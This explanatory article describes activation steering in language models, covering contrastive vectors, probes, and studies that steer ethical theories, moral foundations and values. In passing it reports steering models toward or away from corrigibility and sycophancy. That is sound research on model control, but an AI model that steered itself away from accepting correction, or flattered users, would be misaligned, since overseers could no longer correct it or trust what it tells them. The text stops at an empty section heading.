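# Using activation steering to change the goals and ethical theories a language model applies in decisions

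## What activation steering is, and what changing a goal or an ethical theory would mean

Activation steering is a technique for changing a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt, which are the two usual methods. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that predicts the next piece of a text. It converts the text into lists of numbers and transforms them in many steps. Partway through, an engineer adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's own.

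Early steering vectors for language models changed things like topic and tone. Researchers have since tried to steer ethical theories such as utilitarianism, human values such as benevolence, generosity in economic games, and the goals of agents carrying out tasks. They don't yet know whether a vector labelled "utilitarian" makes a model more utilitarian or changes something broader, such as a readiness to moralise, that a vector labelled "duty" would also change.

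### How a model runs, and where the edit goes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called its activation. In GPT-2-XL, the OpenAI model used in the early experiments, each list has 1,600 numbers. The model then updates the lists in a series of layers. Each layer uses a token's list and information from the tokens before it to compute new numbers, which it adds to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the input, and repeats the process.

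Layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so a vector that an engineer adds at layer 13 is still part of the total that layer 14 reads. The edit itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's state at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h, and α is the dose, a number that sets how much of v is added. A negative dose pushes h in the opposite direction.

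The difficult part is finding v. Earlier researchers ran a separate optimisation for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used subtraction instead, a method they call activation addition. They ran the model on "Love" and then on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added the resulting vector, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a weddings vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. The method grew out of posts on the forum LessWrong. The forum's index page, *Activation Engineering*, dates the GPT-2-XL post to 13 May 2023 and lists one from six weeks earlier about steering a maze-solving agent toward the top right.

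### Building the vector

One pair of words is a noisy sample. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, and also in spelling, frequency and whatever else the model registers about them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead, and most later work follows some version of their procedure. (Later papers often cite it as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024.)

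They began with two-option questions. One asks whether the model would consent to being changed so that it speaks in more slang; option (A) consents and option (B) declines. From each question they made two prompts, identical except for the last letter. In one the letter matched the behaviour they wanted, here corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by the developers. In the other it matched the opposite. This set of pairs is the contrast. They ran the model on both prompts, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, subtracted, and averaged over all N pairs:

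v = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the wanted and unwanted answer to question i. Whatever the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction, and whatever varies at random from pair to pair shrinks in the average. A systematic difference survives both. Panickssery and colleagues note that the activations always separate by which letter the prompt ends in, so if the wanted answer were always (A), the result would partly be a vector for the letter A.

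Researchers chose the layer to steer by trial and error. They tested every layer on held-out questions, at steering strengths of 1 and −1, and found the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

Position covers two choices, where the activations are read and where the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues added v to every token after the user's prompt. The reading position can greatly affect how well steering works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) changed only which text and which tokens supplied the activations, and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. Reading the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour gave an average success rate of 47.6% across three models, compared with 19.8% for averaging over the tokens of finished answers that displayed the behaviour. The tasks included mentioning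 cats, writing with emoji and refusing requests, so the percentages do not carry over to ethics. But two "utilitarian" vectors from the same model could differ considerably if one team took activations from an instruction to be utilitarian and the other took them from finished utilitarian answers.

The last setting is the dose, the number that multiplies v. Too small a dose has no visible effect, and Panickssery and colleagues found that large doses degraded the text, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers. The same dose can also be large in one study and small in another. If v has length 1, a dose of 2 adds a vector that is 50% as long as a state of length 4 but only 1% as long as a state of length 200, so doses can be compared across models only relative to the length of the state.

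### An example in three dimensions

Suppose activations had three entries and each had a readable meaning, which is unrealistic. The entries are the weight on consequences, the weight on duties, and how morally charged the text is. Each of two dilemmas has one answer based on welfare and one based on duty.

| | Welfare answer | Duty answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 3, 4) | (2, −2, 0) |
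| Dilemma 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | (4, −2, 0) |

The mean difference is v = (3, −2, 0). If the model's state on a new dilemma is h = (1, 2, 3), a dose of 0.5 changes it to (2.5, 1, 3), which puts more weight on consequences and less on duties, and leaves the moral charge the same. A dose of 2 changes it to (7, −2, 3), which is outside the range of the table. Later layers then have to process a state unlike those the model normally produces, so garbled text would not be surprising.

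If we instead subtract answers about bus timetables, with activations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), from the same welfare answers, the differences are (2, 0, 4) and (4, 0, 2), and their mean is (3, 0, 3). At a dose of 0.5, this vector changes h to (2.5, 2, 4.5). The weight on consequences rises by as much as before, but the weight on duties stays the same and the text becomes more moralistic. A researcher who scored only utilitarian content could not tell the two vectors apart.

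Contrasting the duty answers with the bus timetables in the same way gives a "duty" vector of (0, 2, 3). Its cosine with the "utilitarian" vector is 0.59, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The vectors are named after rival theories but point largely the same way, because both contain the difference between moral talk and bus timetables.

### Two other recipes

The mean difference has two common alternatives. One comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which divides the work into reading, or finding where a model represents a concept, and control, or changing that representation. To read a concept, the researchers show the model texts that contain more or less of it, record the activations, and take differences between them. Their vector is the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which the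 differences vary most.

The other method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the activations of wanted answers from those of unwanted ones. The probe's learned weights, a list of numbers as long as the activation, are used as v.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the three methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13. The mean difference gave the wanted answer the highest average probability for all seven behaviours they tested. For corrigibility, that probability was 86%, compared with 79% for the probe and 64% for the principal direction. They also proved that the mean difference minimises the expected squared distance between the shifted unwanted activations and the wanted ones. The proof concerns only distances between activations, so the contrast may still have captured the wrong thing.

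The principal direction's poor score may be partly because Im and Li's formula omits a step that Zou and colleagues use when they extract a process such as lying, which is to first flip the sign of every other difference. In the toy example, the differences (2, −2, 0) and (4, −2, 0) vary only in their first entry, so without the flip the principal direction is (1, 0, 0) and the duty part is lost. With the flip, the principal direction is exactly that of (3, −2, 0).

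### Goals, values and ethical theories

A goal is an outcome that an agent chooses successive actions to bring about. Someone whose goal is to keep a friend alive tonight will hide him and, if the hiding place fails, try something else. A value, such as benevolence or security, is broader. An agent uses it to rank options across many situations, and no single outcome completes it. An ethical theory is an account of what makes acts right or wrong.

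Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare for everyone affected. The past matters only through its effects. In the classic version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, breaking a promise is wrong only because of how it affects people. Deontology is the family of theories that judge an act by the duties or rules it follows or breaks. The encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) places it among theories of which choices are required, forbidden or permitted, and contrasts it with consequentialism, the family that includes utilitarianism. Studies of language models most often use Immanuel Kant's version of deontology. In virtue ethics, which starts from character, the question is what an honest or kind person would do and for what reasons.

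An old case shows how the three relate. Your friend is inside your house when a murderer comes to the door and asks whether your friend is there. The question is whether you may lie.

A utilitarian says yes, since the lie probably saves a life and does little harm. A virtue ethicist can also say yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) says that an honest person treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason not to make it. Loyalty or compassion can therefore outweigh that reason, and the person who lies can still be honest.

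Kantian ethics does not clearly forbid lying to a murderer at the door, although Kant did in a 1797 essay and people usually take that as the Kantian answer. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, applies two of Kant's own tests to the case and gets different results. The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that one could not will everyone to follow. On her reading, a principle fails this test when universal practice would stop the action from achieving its purpose. False promises fail because nobody would believe them if everybody made them. The lie to the murderer passes because he assumes you do not know that he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. The Formula of Humanity requires treating people always as ends and never merely as means, and Korsgaard takes this to rule out any act to which the other person could not possibly assent.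 Every lie fails this test, because a lie only works on someone who does not know it is one. She concludes that Kantian ethics needs special principles for dealing with evil. Cambridge Blog's *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025) argues that the 1797 essay belongs to the philosophy of law, where Kant worried that a right to lie would undermine contracts.

A utilitarian and a Kantian can reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons, and two people who both apply Kant's theory faithfully can disagree. If steering switches a model's answer from "tell the truth" to "lie", the experimenter therefore knows that the verdict changed, but not which theory, if any, the model now applies.

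Changing the facts of the case helps tell the theories apart. If the murderer announces his purpose, Korsgaard allows that universal lying might no longer work, because he would expect a lie, in which case Universal Law would no longer permit it. A utilitarian who thinks this murderer will be fooled still lies. If instead the friend has slipped out of the back door and a lie would send the murderer after him, a utilitarian who knows this tells the truth. A model that had taken on one of these theories would change its verdicts with the facts in the way that theory does. In an experiment, "changing an ethical theory" can mean little more than this, and it requires no view on whether a model holds convictions.

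### Why anyone wants this kind of control

Much of the demand comes from the fact that one model serves people who disagree about values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model steerably pluralistic if its answer to a question faithfully reflects a requested attribute, such as a culture, a particular value, or a philosophical or political school of thought. They argue that a model tuned so heavily to one outlook that it cannot adopt another is of little use to people who do not share that outlook.

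The uses that Sorensen and colleagues list include personalised writing assistants, mental health support, and the simulation of social systems, where researchers want artificial respondents with differing views. On social simulation, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset that attempts to simulate 1,500 users with synthetic profiles. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that defining an attribute too broadly invites stereotypes.

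None of this requires activation steering, since a sentence in the prompt can also request a perspective. The main reason to use a vector is that its strength, α, can be adjusted smoothly, unlike the wording of a prompt. Turner and colleagues add, more speculatively, that some combinations of traits may be so rare in the training text that no prompt brings them out, but a vector might.

Faithfulness is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an output to be faithful to the requested perspective, not merely different. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that faithfulness to an ethical framework may be easy to check, because a hard dilemma may have only one faithful answer under it. But at least under Kant's ethics, the murderer at the door has more than one faithful answer, so a grader has to look at the reasons given.

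### What a study can measure, and against what

Five outcomes are available, and they support different conclusions.

- The stated attitude is how far the model agrees with a general claim, for instance that lying is always wrong. Questionnaires collect this cheaply.
- The reasons given are the considerations in its answer: the friend's life, the duty of truthfulness, what a loyal person would do.
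- The verdict is the option it picks, to lie or not to lie.
- Action is what it does when its output has effects in some environment. An agent running a simulated front desk either sends the false message or does not. Evidence about goals has to come from here, and from several steps in a row.
- Persistence is whether the change shows up in situations unlike the ones that supplied the contrast, which vectors do not always manage.

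The ethical theory a model states may not match its decisions or how it makes them. A model might agree that only outcomes matter and still refuse to lie. It might also lie and then give a justification that played no part in the choice, since the justification is just more generated text. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares models on decisions made for different organisations, reports that in one domain models with similar accuracy scored very differently on how well they followed the organisation's way of deciding. Philosophers have the same difficulty when judging people's character from their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on virtue calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one action, or even several similar ones, especially without knowing their reasons.

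Each of the five needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the unsteered model's answers to the same questions. If that model already picks the utilitarian option 80% of the time, steering it toward utilitarianism can raise the rate by at most 20 percentage points.

The next comparison is with a random vector of the same size. Suppose the unsteered model picks the utilitarian option in 20% of two-option dilemmas. Steering in any direction that disrupts how the model processes the question will make its choices more random, so the score will rise toward 50% with no change in ethics. If random vectors produce the same rise, the rise is not evidence that the utilitarian vector changed the model's ethics. A further comparison, with the vector for the rival theory, detects the timetable problem from the toy example, which random vectors would miss.

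A plain instruction can also change a model's answers. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. For corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.83 with the steering vector, 0.79 with the instruction and 0.93 with both. For preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later, the vector raised the probability from 0.49 to 0.66, but the instruction alone raised it to 0.81. For sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, the vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and the instruction raised it to 0.67.

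## Evidence from probes: whether models represent ethical theories separately

A steering vector is unlikely to make a model more utilitarian, rather than more moralistic in general, unless utilitarian considerations have their own direction in the model's activations. Researchers look for such directions with probes, which are simple classifiers whose weights can also serve as steering vectors.

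Suppose we want to know whether a model registers that someone in a story broke a promise. We run it on many stories, half of them with a broken promise, record the activation h of the last token at one layer, and fit

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting chooses w and b so that p is close to 1 for the broken promises and close to 0 for the rest. We then test the probe on stories that we left out of the fitting. This step matters because activations are so long. With 64 examples and 2,048 numbers per activation, some w will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if we assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

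A probe that is accurate on new stories may still have picked up something that goes along with broken promises, such as the word "promised". And even if the activations contain the right information, the model may not use it. In the case of the murderer at the door, a probe could probably detect whether he knocked at the front or the back, but this presumably doesn't affect whether the model recommends lying. Xu and Sun (2026) mention two established checks in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. One compares the probe with a control task that a probe could solve without the property. The other changes the property inside the model and requires the model's other properties to stay the same.

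### Five frameworks in six models

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on ETHICS, a five-part benchmark of short scenarios. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts never named a theory, and each part of the benchmark had its own question.

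| Part of the benchmark | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Given this excuse, should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Which of these two scenarios is preferable? |
| Virtue | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? |

Each probe predicts the correct answer to its own part's question. None of them detects which theory the model is applying.

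In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarianism probe 84%. The main evidence comes from testing probes trained on one part with questions from another. The researchers reasoned that if the model had a single direction for good and bad, every probe should do about equally well on every part. In Llama 3.3, the deontology probe was 67% accurate on the virtue questions, but the commonsense probe was only 51% accurate on justice, which is about chance. The pattern was different in other models. In Mistral-7B, probes from the other four parts were close to chance on virtue, and in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model the commonsense probe failed on all the other parts.

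Xu and colleagues conclude that uneven transfer rules out a single good/bad dimension. I don't think it does.

A model with only one good/bad direction could also produce uneven transfer, because the five questions differ so much in form. The answer to "Does this behaviour reflect this trait?" is yes when the behaviour is cruel and the trait is cruelty, so even a perfect detector of good and bad would fail on it. The utilitarianism probe learned which of two scenarios is better, and most of the other prompts don't contain two scenarios to compare.

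Two checks that the researchers added after submitting the paper strengthen this doubt. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly, so the probes depend partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. Steering along the probe directions changed how often the model answered A or B but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate.

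The study also asks whether disagreement between theories inside a model makes its answers less stable. For each scenario, the researchers took the outputs of the deontology probe, p_d, and the utilitarianism probe, p_u, and computed a conflict score:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), with c = 2|p − 0.5|

The factor c measures how confident a probe is. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.64, while 0.9 and 0.45 give 0.045, because the second probe's output is close to 0.5. The researchers then sampled ten answers per scenario and measured how evenly the answers split between A and B. Scenarios with more conflict tended to have more evenly split answers, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.32 in Llama 3.3.

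Those correlations account for roughly a tenth of the variation, and Xu and colleagues point out that hard scenarios could cause both the conflict and the split answers. Two probes can also disagree with high confidence simply because at least one of them is unreliable on that scenario, since in the transfer results the probes stayed highly confident on questions they got wrong.

Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence* uses a cleaner design that varies the kind of reasoning and the verdict separately. It includes rule-based and consequence-based questions, and pairs each kind with both permissive and prohibitive judgments.

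### Different directions with the same effect

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan went on to intervene on the activations in *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The abstract lists six moral systems and 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Xu and Sun cite the paper under another title and give the number of models as 11. Weilun Xu is an author of both papers, so the set of models probably changed between versions of the workshop paper.

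The study reports that the moral signal the models use lies in a small shared subspace of a few dimensions out of the thousands available. It relates this subspace to endorsement, or how far the model approves of something. Each moral system has its own distinguishable direction in the subspace, but in interventions one system's direction can substitute for another's.

An example with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number represents approval and the second represents the kind of reason, with the duty direction at (2, 1) and the utilitarian direction at (2, −1). A probe that reads the second number can always tell the two directions apart. But if the later layers use only the first number to produce the answer, adding either vector changes the answer by the same amount.

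In real models, how well one direction replaces another depends on the moral system researchers target, so the later layers presumably make some use of the differences between the systems. Steering changed endorsement and the emphasis on particular frameworks at comparable rates, and the models continued to reason with several frameworks. If steering toward duty changes a model's reasons, it will therefore probably change its endorsement too.

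The subspace already exists in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, reshapes it more than later training on human preferences does.

### Moral judgment and the word "morally"

The shared part may be broader than ethics. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) begins with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the request for any kind of judgment, or just to the word "morally".

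To separate moral differences from other differences in value, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, others differ by a standard of prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and a third group only describes better and worse things. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227. They ran each pair through 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once with "morally" at the end and once without.

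The researchers focused on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In each model they had already identified ten heads that affect moral answers, by copying a head's output from one version of a prompt into the other and measuring how much the answer changed. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect when the subject was manners or prudence, whereas heads specialised in morality should have accounted for less. The moral-to-other ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The heads also mattered beyond these short phrases. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

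Liga and colleagues also found a single direction that shifted all three kinds of judgment similarly in all 14 models when added at the last token. If they had tested it only on moral prompts, it would have seemed specific to moral judgment.

The models distinguish between the standards. When the researchers asked which standard a phrase concerned, the models agreed with the annotators 81% to 92% of the time. In eight models, the researchers located the direction for this category and removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, the preference for the morally better version fell by 2% to 11%, and preferences about the other pairs fell by less or not at all. So the models use the category a little in moral verdicts. The researchers did not add more of this direction, so the result does not show what steering with it would do.

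The team used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Most of the features that had looked moral responded to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt much more than to what the phrase was about. A "utilitarian" vector built from prompts that contain the word "utilitarian" could easily represent the word more than the theory in the same way.

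*Disambiguating Moral Circuits* does not compare ethical theories. If its general evaluation direction overlaps with the endorsement subspace, much of what rival theories share would have little to do with ethics. But this overlap is a guess, and the two studies used different prompts and methods.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, suggest that vocabulary has a larger role. They hypothesize that a prompt's surface wording selects which family of features dominates, and that the model answers within that frame. The model might then give different answers to the same choice between one life and five depending on whether the story is about railway levers or hospital beds.

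The evidence for this is thin so far. The researchers gave one model 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, a tool that attaches AI-written descriptions to neurons, to list the most active neurons. Only about 5% of these had descriptions related to ethics, and some of the prominent groups reflected the setting of the story. But a small share of neurons can still have a large effect, and the researchers did not test this by altering activations. The comparison with and without "morally" is closer to a causal test. In it, the wording affected the features much more than the relative role of the ten heads. The comparison changed only one word at the end of a phrase, though, so it does not show what effect changing the setting would have.

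### Six moral foundations are not six ethical theories

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that six moral "frameworks" have distinct directions spanning five dimensions out of a possible six. The frameworks therefore look independent, which seems to conflict with the workshop study's finding of a shared subspace.

The two studies use "framework" for different things. Reblitz-Richardson's six frameworks are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory about the concerns behind people's moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson states in a footnote that they are not positions such as deontology or utilitarianism. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both discuss a case about loyalty, so a model could distinguish loyalty from care without distinguishing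 utilitarianism from Kantian ethics.

The five dimensions are also weaker evidence than they appear. The analysis first subtracts the average of the six directions, which limits them to at most five dimensions, and six random directions also span about five. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the result only rules out a collapse into one or two dimensions.

The angles between the directions are more informative. Each probe learned to separate sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences matched in length, structure and topic. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26. The same procedure gave 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment. So the moral directions are distinct but overlap, which fits a shared subspace. The experiment had no control set of emotional but non-moral sentences, so the overlap might reflect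 emotional charge rather than morality.

A further control shows how much the choice of contrast sentences matters. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.013 to 0.53, which is an example of the bus-timetable problem in a real model.

The direction for a moral conflict is also not just a combination of the directions for the foundations involved. For dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as care against authority, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by the two foundations' directions. Much of the rest may reflect the dilemmas' more narrative style.

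The study covers three base models from one family, and its causal evidence is preliminary. Adding or removing a foundation's direction changed the text, but the study didn't test random directions for comparison, and the largest effects came at steering strengths that pushed the activations outside their normal range. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that theories can substitute for one another, which concerns the effects of interventions.

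### What each picture predicts for steering

Suppose a researcher adds a "utilitarian" vector and asks the model whether to lie to the murderer at the door.

If the model uses a separate direction for each theory when deciding, adding the utilitarian vector should make it give more weight to the friend's life and less to truthfulness, and adding a "duty" vector should do the reverse. The effect should also depend on the facts of the case. If the friend has left by the back door, the model steered with the utilitarian vector should favour telling the truth.

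If the theories share an endorsement subspace, both vectors should move the verdict in much the same direction, with only a small difference in the reasons. Either vector could easily outperform a random one. Subtracting one theory's direction from the other's removes the shared part, but this may not help much. In the two-number example, the subtraction leaves (0, 2), which the later layers do not use.

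Xu and Sun propose that the shared part represents a request to apply some ethical theory rather than a particular one. If they are right, steering with either vector should add both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning to the answer, without necessarily changing the verdict.

The effects of a vector for evaluation in general would depend on how the researcher phrases the question. The model would become more likely to call the lie acceptable and, when asked separately, to call telling the truth acceptable. A utilitarian who expects the lie to save the friend cannot accept both. The vector should also make the model rate rude remarks and ugly murals more favorably.

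If the vector mainly encodes a template or a cue word, its effect should shrink when the researcher rewords the question. If it encodes a preference for answering A, swapping the two options will make the model look less utilitarian at the same steering strength.

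## Steering values and moral concerns, measured by questionnaires

Psychologists measure people's values with questionnaires, and researchers can ask a language model the same questions before and after steering it. These researchers have used two psychological theories in particular. Neither is an ethical theory, but one predicts which other values should change when one value does, so it is useful for testing what a steering vector represents.

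### The questionnaires and their scoring

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Benevolence (concern for the people close to you) is compatible with universalism (concern for everyone) but conflicts with achievement, and self-direction conflicts with conformity. A vector that makes a model more benevolent in Schwartz's sense should therefore also make it value universalism more and achievement less.

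In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each one. One item, in paraphrase, describes someone who finds it very important to help the people around them. Respondents choose from six answers, starting with "not like me at all".

The other theory is Moral Foundations Theory, whose categories Reblitz-Richardson probed, though its questionnaires leave out liberty. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" concerns, and loyalty, authority and sanctity (which some researchers call purity) as "binding" ones. In half of the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with statements, such as that people should stay loyal to relatives who have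 done something wrong.

Models often reply to such items with prose, or with the same digit every time. Many researchers therefore ignore the written answer and read the probabilities of the possible digits. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, score each item as

score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 6·p₆

where pₖ is the probability that the model answers k. Suppose it gives 5% to the answer 2, 10% to 3, 25% to 4, 40% to 5 and 20% to 6. The score is 4.6. If steering changes this to 5% for 3, 15% for 4, 45% for 5 and 35% for 6, the score rises to 5.1, although the most likely answer is 5 both times. A higher score therefore does not always mean that the model would write a different answer.

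### Whether the model is answering the questions

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes two items that catch careless respondents. In the original English version, respondents rate whether being good at maths is morally relevant and whether it is better to do good than bad. Andersen and Dichas required a low rating on the item designed to get one and a high rating on the other. Of 1,282 Norwegians who had answered the questionnaire, 92.2% did this. A model that answered at random would do so 25% of the time.

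Three of the six models the researchers tested fell far short. Their average scores still looked human because they answered near the middle of the scale whatever the question. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed with 99% probability when 1 was the lowest rating but only 30% when the researchers reversed the scale, so it was probably responding to the digits more than to their meaning.

Reversing the scale also affected the two models that passed both ways. The researchers measured how far a model's five scores x were from the Norwegian average μ with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

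d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the Norwegians' scores, so a gap counts for less in directions where the Norwegians differ a lot from one another. For Google's Gemma 4, d² was 5.42 with the normal scale and 2.80 with the reversed one. Researchers who used only one version could mistake a change of this size for a change in moral outlook.

### Steering one moral concern at a time

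Andersen and Dichas then compared two ways of changing the scores. In one, they told the model in the system prompt that it was a Norwegian adult taking a survey, who was raised in a Nordic welfare state and had a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Averaged over both versions of the scale, this reduced d² from 3.65 to 2.05 in Gemma 4 and from 6.26 to 2.37 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B also began to pass the attention check with the scale reversed. The prompt contained none of the survey's results, but the word "moderate" may account for some of the improvement, because Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B had both rated care and fairness higher than Norwegians do.

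Their other method, activation addition, used a vector computed from one pair of contrasting sentences. Its effects on Gemma 4 rarely matched the labels, as these scores out of 36 show.

| Steering | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
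| Toward individualizing concerns | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Toward binding concerns | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The loyalty vector raised authority more than loyalty. The individualizing vector, which should have raised care and fairness, lowered both and raised loyalty by 6.5 points, more than the loyalty vector did. The binding vector lowered all five scores. Steering toward betrayal reduced d² to 1.87, which makes Gemma look more like an average Norwegian, but only because it reduced the differences between the foundations. In the two larger Qwen models, the loyalty vector removed nearly all of those differences.

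This is a weak test of activation steering in general. The researchers used one sentence pair per vector and one layer for every model. They chose the steering strength by trying several values on NorMistral-7B, a model that had failed the attention check. They did not compare their vectors with random ones.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from much more text. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of the five foundations, plus a similar number about breaches of social convention. To get a care vector, for example, they subtracted the average activation for the social convention scenarios from the average for the care scenarios. Unlike the bus timetables in the toy example, the social convention scenarios also describe someone breaking a norm, so the subtraction should remove much of what all norm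 violations have in common.

The study steered 14 models and used a newer version of the questionnaire, with ratings from 1 to 5. The steering strength went up to 20% of the typical length of a model's activation vector, in either direction. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score for that foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength.

That result is less impressive because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest reliable rise on the same questionnaire. The effects were also modest. For the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the slope was 1.42, so the largest dose raised the rating by about 0.3 points. Each slope measures only the foundation its vector is named after, so a care vector that also raised the loyalty and authority ratings would score just as well.

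Their maps of the activations suggest that steering toward one moral concern is likely to shift others too. Activations for texts about loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, and those for fairness were closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. This fits the Norwegian result, in which steering Gemma toward loyalty also raised its authority score, although Gemma was not among the 14 models.

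### Steering with a few features

A foundation vector may mix several things together, and its 4,000 or so numbers don't reveal what they are. The sparse autoencoders that Liga and colleagues used to study moral words offer a way to take it apart, because they write each activation as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(h) is how strongly that feature is active (zero for almost all features at any given token), and b is a constant. Researchers then find the texts where a feature is most active and describe what those texts have in common.

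Yu and colleagues did this with 50,000 web documents. GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, and people checked them. Among the features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the care vector, one responded to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. One authority feature responded to government regulation, and another to mentions of national leaders. These descriptions name topics, and a person can read a lot about governments without thinking that people should obey them, so the descriptions alone do not establish that the features represent a moral concern.

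The researchers took the ten features closest to each foundation vector, added their directions together, and rescaled the result to length 1. They steered four models with this ten-feature vector and with the foundation vector, each at its own best layer. The ten-feature vector had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons.

A small part of the foundation vector is therefore enough to change the ratings. But the features aren't independent evidence for the foundation vector, because the researchers picked them for their similarity to it. At the highest steering strength, the ten-feature vector also lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with less than one point for the whole-foundation vector.

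### Values in ordinary answers and values on request

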